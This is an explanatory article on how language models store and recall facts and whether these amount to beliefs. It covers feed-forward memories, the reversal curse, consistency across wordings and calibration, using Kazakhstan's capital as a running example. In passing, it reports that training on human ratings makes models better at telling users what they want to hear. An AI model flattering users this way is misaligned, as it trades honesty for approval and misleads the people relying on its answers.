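# How AI systems represent and retrieve knowledge without stable beliefs

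## What belief requires, and where AI systems keep information

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people now use them to look things up. The answer to a factual question can come from three places: the numbers set inside the model during training, the text it has been given, or an outside source such as a search engine or database. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether any of these places holds anything like a belief, partly because they disagree about what belief is and partly because they disagree about the machines themselves.

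### Belief and knowledge

Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than most people do. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define it as the attitude people have when they regard something as true, with examples ranging from 2 + 2 = 4 to the existence of God. Belief in this sense doesn't require a creed or reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of people believing that they have heads. The object of a belief is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. Sentences in different languages can express the same proposition, as "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" do.

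Philosophers often say that belief aims at truth, meaning that a false belief is faulty because it is false. Someone who believes that a shop is open when it is shut has made a mistake, while someone who merely wishes it were open has not. Belief also guides action. If Heddy boards up her windows and stocks up on food, her belief that a hurricane may be coming helps explain why, but only together with her wish to come through it safely. A person with other wishes might hold the same belief and act quite differently, so no single piece of behaviour is the mark of a given belief.

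Beliefs also combine to produce new ones. Someone who believes that the museum closes on Mondays and that today is Monday will normally conclude that the museum is closed. Changing one belief tends to change others, so some philosophers compare a person's beliefs to a map, where moving a mountain north also changes its distance from the coast. Others compare them to stored sentences. Changing one sentence leaves the rest as they were until the person infers what else should change, which would explain why people sometimes hold inconsistent views.

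Beliefs also last while the believer isn't thinking about them. In the encyclopedia's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then mentions it to a daughter during a video about molluscs. Philosophers call Kai's belief dispositional during those days and occurrent when it comes to mind. The belief should last until Kai has a reason to give it up, and no longer. Some philosophers even hold that a being must be able to revise its beliefs rationally to have any.

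Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a belief. Representationalists hold that a believer has an internal representation with the same content as the belief. The representation must also play the right role, which includes being available for inference and for deciding what to do. Dispositionalists treat the inner machinery as incidental and look at how a being tends to act and react. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel (2022) holds that believing there is beer in the fridge means having the dispositions typical of someone who believes it, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer and being surprised to find none. Interpretationists, most notably Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system believes something if an observer who attributes that belief to it, along with other beliefs and desires, captures the pattern in its behaviour. The choice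 of account determines what would count as evidence that a machine has beliefs, since only representationalists have to look inside it.

Knowledge enters because the traditional analysis builds it out of belief. On that analysis a person S knows that P if and only if:

1. P is true;
2. S believes that P;
3. S has a justification for believing that P.

A lucky guess fails the third condition. Philosophers have found cases in which all three conditions hold and the person still seems not to know. Few now think the analysis is complete, but most still accept that knowledge requires belief. If they are right, a system without beliefs knows nothing, however many questions it answers correctly. This conclusion is awkward because, as Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, leading models have matched or exceeded human performance on tests of graduate-level scientific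 knowledge. Either such systems have beliefs after all, or "what the model knows" is a figure of speech, or there can be knowledge without belief, as a minority of philosophers would allow.

### How a language model works

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large collection of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to that sum and passes on the result. The weights and the layout of the units determine what the network computes.

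The network operates on tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes for every token in the vocabulary the probability that this one comes next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model should give a high probability to "Louisiana" as the next word and a very low one to "banana". Software then picks one of the likelier tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Repeating these steps produces an answer of any length. Because of the randomness, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

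Most current models use an architecture called the transformer. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that at this point is much the same wherever the token occurs. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, giving more weight to the earlier tokens that are more relevant. For example, the vector for "Orleans" takes in information from "New", so later layers can treat the two words as the name of an American city. A small neural network called a feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. The model predicts the next word using only the last token's vector in the last layer, so any information it uses from the text must have reached that vector by then.

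Pre-training sets the values of the weights. An algorithm takes passages from a corpus that often runs to trillions of words, feeds the network the beginning of each, and compares the network's prediction with the actual next token. It then adjusts the weights slightly so that the network would give that token a higher probability next time. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of competing answers, aiming to make it helpful, honest and harmless. They also train the most advanced models to write out a chain of reasoning before answering.

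Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, whether or not the text is true. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that training on human ratings makes models better at telling users what they want to hear, but they do not conclude that models are indifferent to truth. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth in at least some domains as a by-product. A network might likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict text. Only studying trained models can settle whether any of them does.

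### The name of Kazakhstan's capital

The capital of Kazakhstan is a convenient test case because its name has changed twice in recent years. The country's first president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, moved the capital from Almaty to Akmola in 1997, and Akmola became Astana in 1998. On 23 March 2019 his successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, signed a decree that renamed the city Nur-Sultan in Nazarbayev's honour. The decree took effect immediately, according to Xinhua's *Kazakhstan renames capital from Astana to Nur-sultan* (2019). On 17 September 2022 Tokayev signed a constitutional amendment and a decree that restored the name Astana.

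News reports differ on the day the city got its old name back. According to the Astana Times' *President Tokayev Signs Decree Limiting Presidential Term*, the change took effect immediately, on 17 September. The broadcaster RFE/RL and the Russian news agency TASS give 19 September, the day the decree appeared in print. The name has not changed since. A new constitution took effect on 1 July 2026 (Kemelova, *Kazakhstan's New Constitution Takes Effect*, 2026), and its Article 2 makes the city of Astana the capital (Constitute Project, *Kazakhstan 2026*, 2026).

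Texts from different years therefore give different names for the city, and most were correct when written. A model whose training text ends in early 2022 has no information about the restoration. The current name is also the one used before 2019, so a model may answer "Astana" either because its training covered the events of 2022 or because twenty years of older text outweigh three and a half years of text containing "Nur-Sultan". The answer alone does not show which explanation applies, but asking the model when the city last changed its name would help.

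### Three stores

The weights are numbers produced by training. They contain no readable list of capitals, and they stay the same throughout a conversation. When a user tells a chatbot about the decree of 2022, the weights don't change, and the next user gets the same network. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model can answer from its weights alone, without helpful text in its input. The term leaves open whether this is knowledge in the philosophers' sense.

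The context is all the text the model has when it produces its next word: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the model's own earlier output, including any reasoning it has written out. As the network processes this text, it computes activations, the temporary vectors that pass from layer to layer. They belong with the context because they depend on it. Pasting in a travel guide from 2020 adds the name Nur-Sultan to the context and changes the activations, but only for that conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein note that each new conversation starts with the model in the same state and with no memory of earlier prompts. So if a model gives one user "Astana" and another "Nur-Sultan", and its developer has not retrained it in between, the difference must come from the contexts or from chance.

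Outside stores include search indices, databases, web pages and files of notes. Millière and Buckner mention them in connection with agents, systems that join a language model to external tools and databases. An outside store keeps its contents whether or not any model is running, and a person can correct an entry without retraining anything. Its contents influence an answer only after software copies them into the context. For example, a retrieval index is a searchable collection of documents from which software fetches passages that seem relevant to a question. If the index holds both the travel guide from 2020 and the constitution of 2026, the answer depends heavily on which one the search returns. An assistant that appears to remember a user from last week typically relies on saved notes that software retrieves in the same way.

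### Four kinds of stability

If a belief lasts until there is reason to change it, then stability is part of the evidence for belief. The case for belief in language models looks weakest on this point. Millière and Buckner cite the way models' outputs vary from prompt to prompt as a challenge to the hypothesis that models have stable belief-like states, which play some of the roles of belief, whether or not they are beliefs. Stability is not sufficient for belief, since a printed atlas is stable and has no beliefs. It is also unclear how much stability belief requires, since people waver too. An answer can be stable in one respect but not in another, and the experiments on language models test at least four kinds of stability.

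One requirement for belief is stability across wordings. A user can ask about the same proposition, that Astana is the capital of Kazakhstan, with an open question, a true-or-false question, a question in Russian, or a reversed question about which country has Astana as its capital. Someone who believes the proposition and understands the questions will normally answer all of them consistently. If a model gets one version right and another wrong, the right answer may owe more to that version's resemblance to the training text than to any state with the proposition as its content.

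A model's answer is stable over a conversation if it stays the same as unrelated text accumulates. Suppose a user asks for the name of Kazakhstan's capital, spends forty exchanges on railway timetables, and asks again. Nothing relevant has come up in between, so a different answer would suggest that the first did not rest on anything lasting. A change of name between fiction and fact is not a sign of instability. If the user requests a story set in the capital in 2020, the model should call the city Nur-Sultan in the story, and can still give its current name as Astana afterwards.

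Pushback from a user also tests stability. "No, it's Nur-Sultan" offers very little evidence, while the text of an official decree is strong evidence. A belief should change in response to good evidence but not bare insistence, so a model that never changes its answer does no better on this test than one that always does. If a model's training text ends in early 2022, a user who reports the return to "Astana" is right, and the model would be wrong to keep its old answer.

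Stability across sources matters when the stores disagree, or when two documents in the same store do, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. A model's weights might give Nur-Sultan as the name of Kazakhstan's capital, an old travel guide might match them, and the current constitution might contradict both. Some sources are better than others, so the answer should sometimes change with the source. It should follow the more recent and more authoritative text, not whichever text happens to be in the context. Accurate sources can also differ on details. Asked when the name Astana came back into force, a system that retrieves the report in The Astana Times will probably give 17 September 2022, and one that retrieves the TASS report will probably give 19 September, even if both run on the same model.

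## How a network stores facts in its weights and recalls them

Many models can name the capital of Kazakhstan from their weights alone. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, have traced much of this ability to the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in a standard transformer.

### The feed-forward block as a memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each feed-forward block works like a lookup table that tolerates partial matches. Leaving out some constants, the block computes

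FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the vector for the current token. Each row of the matrix K is a key, each row of V is the corresponding value, and training sets both. The block takes the dot product of x with every key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. In the simplest version, the function f then turns negative numbers into zero. This leaves one activation per key. The block multiplies each value by its activation and adds the results to the token's vector. Since the last layer turns vectors into scores for words, each value in effect raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others.

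Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the 25 passages that most activated each one. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers the pattern was often a shared last word, such as "substitutes", and in the upper layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, the word a value ranked highest matched the word that followed its key's most activating passage only about 3.5% of the time, which is still far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

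A single prediction also draws on many entries. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word differed from the top-ranked word of every individual value.

Many current models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use a gated version of the block:

FFN(x) = (f(xGᵀ) ⊙ xKᵀ)V

The symbol ⊙ means that the block multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each value now has two keys, one in G and one in K, and it contributes much only when the product of the two matches is large. The second factor can be negative, so the same value can push towards a word for one input and away from it for another. The output is still a weighted sum of fixed values, so the comparison with a memory still applies. The percentages from 2020 may not apply, because they come from a small ungated model. Researchers still use the memory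 comparison. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the units of these blocks with the features found by sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to make activations readable.

### A block with two entries

A made-up block with two keys shows how the answer can depend on the wording of a question. Each key's activation is its dot product with the input vector. The first key, (1, 0), adds 2 to the score of "Astana" for each unit of activation, and the second key, (0, 1), adds 3 to the score of "Nur-Sultan". Suppose one wording of the question about Kazakhstan's capital reaches the block as (1, 0.5) and another as (0.6, 0.8). The first wording adds 2 to the score of "Astana" and 1.5 to that of "Nur-Sultan", so the block favors "Astana". The second wording adds 1.2 and 2.4, so the block favors "Nur-Sultan".

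| Input vector | Score of "Astana" | Score of "Nur-Sultan" | Probability of "Astana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1 × 2 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | about 0.62 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | about 0.23 |

The probabilities come from the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total. For the first wording, with only two words in play,

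P(Astana) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.5) ≈ 0.62

The more likely answer changes from "Astana" to "Nur-Sultan" while every weight stays the same. The block holds a tendency towards each name, rather than one name that it sometimes outputs incorrectly, and the input determines which tendency is stronger. Real models have thousands of keys in each of dozens of layers, so a small change in wording doesn't necessarily have such a large effect.

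### From the question to the answer

A block processes one token's vector at a time, but a factual question spreads its information over several tokens. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, bring it together. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only those that the model completed correctly (here with "Apple"). They then disabled parts of the computation and measured the damage. Recall turned out to have three main steps:

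1. Early layers enrich the vector of the subject's last token, here "Music", with information about the subject. When the team read such a vector for "Iron Man" as a list of words, the list included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 words came from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten early feed-forward blocks cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.
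2. The relation, here "is owned by", reaches the last position in the prompt. Preventing the last position from drawing on these words made the correct answer 35% to 45% less probable.
3. In later layers, attention draws the wanted attribute from the subject's vector into the last position. Blocking this route cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

In this prompt, the first step cannot depend on what the user wants to know about the subject, because a token's vector takes in only earlier tokens and the relation comes after the subject. The network therefore gathers a lot of information about Beats Music first and picks out the owner afterwards. Picking out the answer is a substantial step, since just before it, the right answer in GPT-2 ranked on average around 1,000th among the words that the subject's vector favoured.

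Attention layers also store some facts, alongside the feed-forward blocks. An attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and can each look at different tokens. When attention extracted the answer, at least one head had the link between subject and attribute in its own weights in 30% of cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J. Reading intermediate vectors as words is approximate, and less accurate in the early layers.

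### Recall as a sum of pushes

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that the last position in Pythia-2.8b, an openly available model, doesn't simply retrieve one fact with a precise request, as the three steps might suggest. They measured how much each component adds to the score of each possible next word, and for attention heads they also traced the contribution to particular words of the prompt.

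For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to the subject and promote words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Others attend to the relation and promote country names, such as "Spain" and "Italy", whatever the subject is. Mixed heads do both. The feed-forward blocks at the last position also promote countries in general. "Italy" gets the highest total score because it is promoted both as a word connected with the Colosseum and as a country, even if no single component would have ranked it first.

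Subject heads promote facts about the subject even when those facts are irrelevant to the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a head that specialises in sports still promotes "basketball". This does little harm as long as the other components add enough to the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues compare this with testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds a point if the number is even, another adds a point if it is divisible by 3, and the network outputs yes if the total exceeds 1.5, so both conditions must hold.

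The study used a small set of handwritten prompts and counted a prompt as answered if the right word was among the model's top ten predictions, which is a generous standard. But it found similar mechanisms in several other models. If the account holds more widely, a correct answer can be the sum of several weak tendencies, some of them unrelated to the question.

### The dispute over knowledge neurons

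A bolder claim is that single units store single facts. In 2022 Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neurons" for feed-forward units that seemed to store particular facts. Niu and colleagues objected in 2024 that such units capture patterns of wording rather than knowledge.

Some evidence in the 2020 study by Geva and colleagues supports the objection. The study lists the 25 passages that most strongly activate one key in the fifth layer, and 21 of them end in the word "press". Some of these are about pressing buttons, some about journalists and one about a wrestling move, so they share a string of letters rather than a subject. A defender can point to the upper layers, where passages that activate the same key often share a subject without sharing words, and where deleting the last word changes the activation less. But a key that responds to television shows in general has picked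 out a topic, which is much less specific than a fact about any one show.

The evidence that many units combine is a bigger problem for the idea. When a single value did match the layer's overall prediction, 60% of the predicted words were very common ones such as "the" and "of", so the units that act alone seem mostly to complete stock phrases. Hase and colleagues also found that editing weights away from where a fact is supposedly stored can change the fact, so a successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored there. The critics therefore seem right about single neurons. The 2023 experiments support the more modest claim that the early feed-forward blocks together supply much of what the network recalls about a subject.

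### The reversal curse

If a network stored the proposition that A is B, it should be able to recall the fact given either A or B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Reversal Curse* with facts about invented people, which could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model a little further) on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They used 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 paraphrases that kept the order.

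When the test question followed the order of training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right description for a name 50.0% of the time and the right name for a description 96.7% of the time. With the order reversed, the scores were 0.0% and 0.1%. The model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the set, so it had not learned the reversed fact even weakly. Larger models, more data and extra examples of facts in both orders did not help.

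Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 1,000 real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When given the parent from the same pairs, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the training text contained and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. Allen-Zhu and Li reported the same complete failure in models they trained from scratch on synthetic data, so fine-tuning is not the cause.

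GPT-4 easily infers "B is A" when "A is B" appears in the context, so the failure concerns the weights and not logic in general. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every such swap is valid, since "Rex is a dog" does not imply "a dog is Rex". Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by using descriptions that fit only one person.

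One explanation is that a training step on "A is B" makes B more probable after A but does not make A more probable after B. The circuits that Chughtai and colleagues found also run one way, from a subject in the prompt to an attribute in the output. Models can recall a common fact in both directions because the training text contains it in both orders. Many texts say that Astana is the capital of Kazakhstan, and many others say that Kazakhstan's capital is Astana, but few mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer first.

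This suggests changing the training, which several groups have tried. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversals. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, used a new form of training data to raise a billion-weight model's score on reversals from near zero to 50%.

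A network may answer in both directions without having a single representation of the fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models that had overcome the reversal curse through training to fill in masked words. Reversing "A is B" succeeded only if training had at some point hidden A and made the model predict it. Otherwise, reversal accuracy fell to 0% on every dataset where they could run the comparison.

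They then found that the activations for each fact were far from those for its reverse. For a model based on Gemma 3, a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) could not distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and the step from a fact to an unrelated one. The models seemed to have learned the reverse as a second entry. However, the probe could detect only linear relations, so a more complicated link might exist. The models were also small.

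### Stored facts that models fail to recall

These experiments raise the question of how much a current model stores and cannot get at. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, put it to 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave two definitions, in which g(q) is the share of correct answers when a model gets question q eight times:

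- A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of two tasks that supply the original article's text up to the answer.
- A model *knows* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four of a set of short questions, two in the article's direction and two reversed.

The best models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Size helped more with storage than with access. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

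Rare facts were the hardest to recall, even when the models had encoded them. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited, but its direct recall of encoded facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. The reversal curse also persisted in a milder form. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-4's 79% and 33%, which came from a harder set of facts. When the models only had to pick the answer from a list, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. This suggests that the models store the link between the two names in some form but have trouble producing the right name without help.

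The first definition is lenient and the second strict, which widens the gap between them. A hundred words of the original article may also help a model infer an answer as well as recall it, although the researchers tried to remove guessable facts. Still, a wrong answer to a short question is clearly poor evidence that a model has not stored the fact. (Rewording the questions in the same direction made no significant difference to overall scores, which leaves open how often single answers flipped.)

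### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Writing out a chain of reasoning can help a model recall facts even when the question needs no deduction, such as where Oasis played their first show, though it is not obvious why. Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts the models had encoded but not known, compared with 5% to 20% of those they had not encoded. It also reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

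Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why reasoning helps a model recall facts. The first is the extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the length mattered, but adding more filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

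The second reason is that related facts act as cues. The model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The researchers then turned reasoning off and put the recalled facts in the prompt, leaving out the statement that named the tenth king. The model again answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with meaningless filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

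Cues that the model supplies for itself can be false. On the same set of questions, the model answered correctly 41.4% of the time when its reasoning contained only correct facts, and 26.4% of the time when it contained at least one invented fact. On a second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce more invented facts and more wrong answers, which explains part of the difference, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

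Models can also learn to retrieve facts from their weights more effectively. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that adding "think step by step" to the prompt slightly improved recall even in models that already reason, which suggests that these models do not recall as much as they can by default. They also used reinforcement learning to reward the open model GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to trivia questions, and its scores on other sets of questions improved too. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to models that must answer immediately, and attributes the gains mainly to better recall.

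### How stored facts compare with stored beliefs

The facts a network stores share some features of dispositional beliefs. They persist when nobody is asking about them, as Kai's belief about snails does, and they can affect what the model says in any later conversation. The Nepal example shows that recalling one fact can also help the model recall another.

A network does not seem to store a separate entry for each proposition. The work on reversal suggests that "Kazakhstan's capital is Astana" and "Astana is the capital of Kazakhstan" may depend on different associations, each spread over many weights that also serve other facts. This matters most to a representationalist who expects each belief to be one stored representation, since a dispositionalist can ignore the storage and ask only whether the network answers correctly.

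A network can't always recall the facts stored in its weights, because access depends on the cue. This alone doesn't rule out belief, since people also have names on the tip of their tongue, a comparison Calderon and colleagues make. People find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards, too. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as stark as the one they found in networks, where learning a fact in one order didn't help at all with recalling it in the other.

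The weights also have no built-in place to record a fact's source or date. In the formula for the feed-forward block, a value has a strength and a direction, but nothing marks which texts shaped it or when they were written. A network can learn that Kazakhstan restored the name Astana in 2022, but only as a separate fact, which it may not recall when someone asks for the capital. People also forget where they learned things, but they often remember enough to tell old news from new. In the two-entry block above, the second wording produces "Nur-Sultan" because that name has the higher score, and the block cannot check which name is more recent.

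## How answers and probabilities vary with the wording of a question

Two people who ask the same model for the capital of Kazakhstan in different words may get different answers. To find out how much the wording matters, researchers change only the wording of the question, keeping the model's weights fixed, supplying no documents, and not arguing with the model.

### Measuring consistency

The usual measure of consistency comes from Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They assembled 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", and had models fill in the missing word. A model's consistency is the share of pairs of wordings for the same fact that get the same answer, right or wrong. If a model answers "Astana" to three wordings and "Nur-Sultan" to a fourth,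 only three of the six pairs match, so its consistency on that fact is 50%.

The most consistent model tested, the early model BERT-large, scored 61.1% for consistency. It completed 48.1% of the facts correctly in a standard wording but only 29.5% in every wording. It was more consistent on facts it got right at least once (65.2%) than on the rest (48.1%). Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a program that always gives the most common answer for a relation scores 100% for consistency but is right 23.1% of the time.

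Later models seem to do better, although the measures differ. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave the same answer to every paraphrase of around 70% to 85% of benchmark questions, and two to four different answers to the rest. However, *ConsistencyAI* (2025), which varied the demographic group of the person asking instead of the wording, found that some small or older models were more consistent than larger and newer ones, although Grok-4, Grok-3 and GPT-5 ranked highest.

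Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, added a neutral sentence on the same topic before each question, without changing the question itself. For example, a question about a record that the singer Rosalía released in 2019 followed a remark that artists may release records in any year of their career. Across 16 models and six sets of tasks, answers that shifted less were more likely to be right. Exceptions included a cluster of statistics questions that the models consistently answered wrong.

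Other tests translate the question or negate it. A negated question should get the opposite answer. Elazar and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 in which models tended to generate both a fact and its negation, but those models were far weaker than current ones.

Researchers can also ask a model for an answer and later ask whether that answer is correct. A model contradicts itself if it names Astana as the capital of Kazakhstan and then rates that claim as false. The wording of the second question can affect the model's rating. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) report in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own output than when the user supplies it.

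### Contested questions and logical consequences

Models, like people, often give inconsistent answers to contested questions. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) put some 8,000 questions to models in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Their measure of inconsistency runs from 0, for identical answers, to about 0.46, for a complete reversal between two options. The larger models were fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, and more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving, than on controversial ones. Llama 3's inconsistency across related questions was about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights.

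The study tested opinions, so its results don't show that models answer consistently on simple facts and inconsistently on disputed ones. Some of the variation is also reasonable, since someone can believe without contradiction that euthanasia is immoral but should be legal.

A believer should also accept what follows from their beliefs. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this with a set of questions called Leap-of-Thought. They used 696 sets of three statements, such as "birds have wings", "a blackbird is a bird" and "blackbirds have wings", and asked 14 models about each statement separately. When a model accepted the first two statements, it accepted the third between 72.6% (Claude 2.0) and 88.6% (Claude Instant 1.2) of the time. The figure for GPT-4 was 84.7%.

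They also tested the inference in reverse. A model that accepts that a blackbird is a bird but denies that blackbirds have wings should deny that birds have wings, and the models did so 79% to 90% of the time.

These scores don't show that the models inferred anything, because a model that recalled each fact separately would also look perfectly coherent. In this data set, the third statement is true whenever the first two are. Coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 across the models. The backwards test was less correlated with accuracy (0.41), so it is somewhat better evidence of inference. A still better test would use only cases where a model gets the general statement wrong, to see whether the error carries over to the particular one. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

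### Four candidates for credence

Varying answers might reflect degrees of belief. Someone who is 70% sure that Kazakhstan's capital is called Astana has a credence of 0.7, and might sometimes hesitate when asked. Language models also produce probabilities, but it is not obvious that any of these probabilities is a credence.

The network directly computes only the probability of the next word. Multiplying these probabilities for every word in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording, which may be only one of many ways to give the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) that a model may answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, which divides the probability of one answer among several strings. A word can also be likely for reasons unrelated to the truth. For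 example, a story set in 2020 makes "Nur-Sultan" a likely name for Kazakhstan's capital, which is now called Astana.

Counting answers over many samples avoids the first problem. Nakkiran and colleagues had each model answer every question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning. The share of samples in a group estimates the total probability of all the strings z that express the meaning k:

p(k) = Σ P(z | question), summed over every z that means k

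This frequency depends on how much randomness the software allows. If the software always picks the most likely word, the model gives the same answer every time, even when another word was almost as likely.

A third candidate is the confidence a model gives when asked, as in "I am 80% sure". People report their credences this way, and the method can be used with any chatbot. However, the number is generated text, and a model can produce it without using the probabilities behind its answer.

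The fourth is semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings:

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

Suppose a model answers ten times, with "Astana" four times, "It's Astana" twice, "The capital is Astana" once and "Nur-Sultan" three times. The two meanings have frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3, so

H = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3) ≈ 0.88 bits

Treating the four strings as four different answers would give 1.85 bits and greatly overstate the model's uncertainty. An even split between the two names would give 1 bit, and ten identical answers would give 0.

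Semantic entropy can't be a credence in any proposition, because it would still be 0.88 if "Nur-Sultan" had seven of the ten answers. It also doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes using it to detect conflicts between associations in the weights, which are expected for facts that change over time. But the entropy can also be high because a model has learned almost nothing about the subject, or because the question is ambiguous. For example, the answer to "When did Kazakhstan's capital get its name?" could be 1998 or 2022.

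### Calibration before and after post-training

A set of probabilities is calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence, and average the gaps:

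ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 0.9 confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 with 0.6 confidence, of which 30 are right. The first bin has a gap of 0.1 and the second has none, so the error is 0.05.

Confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still be uninformative. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, a model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers measure how well scores separate the two with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

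Stated confidence did badly on this measure in Wu and colleagues' experiments, averaging between 0.49 and 0.54 on the six sets of tasks. Agreement over repeated samples scored between 0.58 and 0.86. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by about 78 percentage points on average. Some earlier studies found that stated confidence was better calibrated than word probabilities in models trained to follow instructions, so the result may depend on the models and questions.

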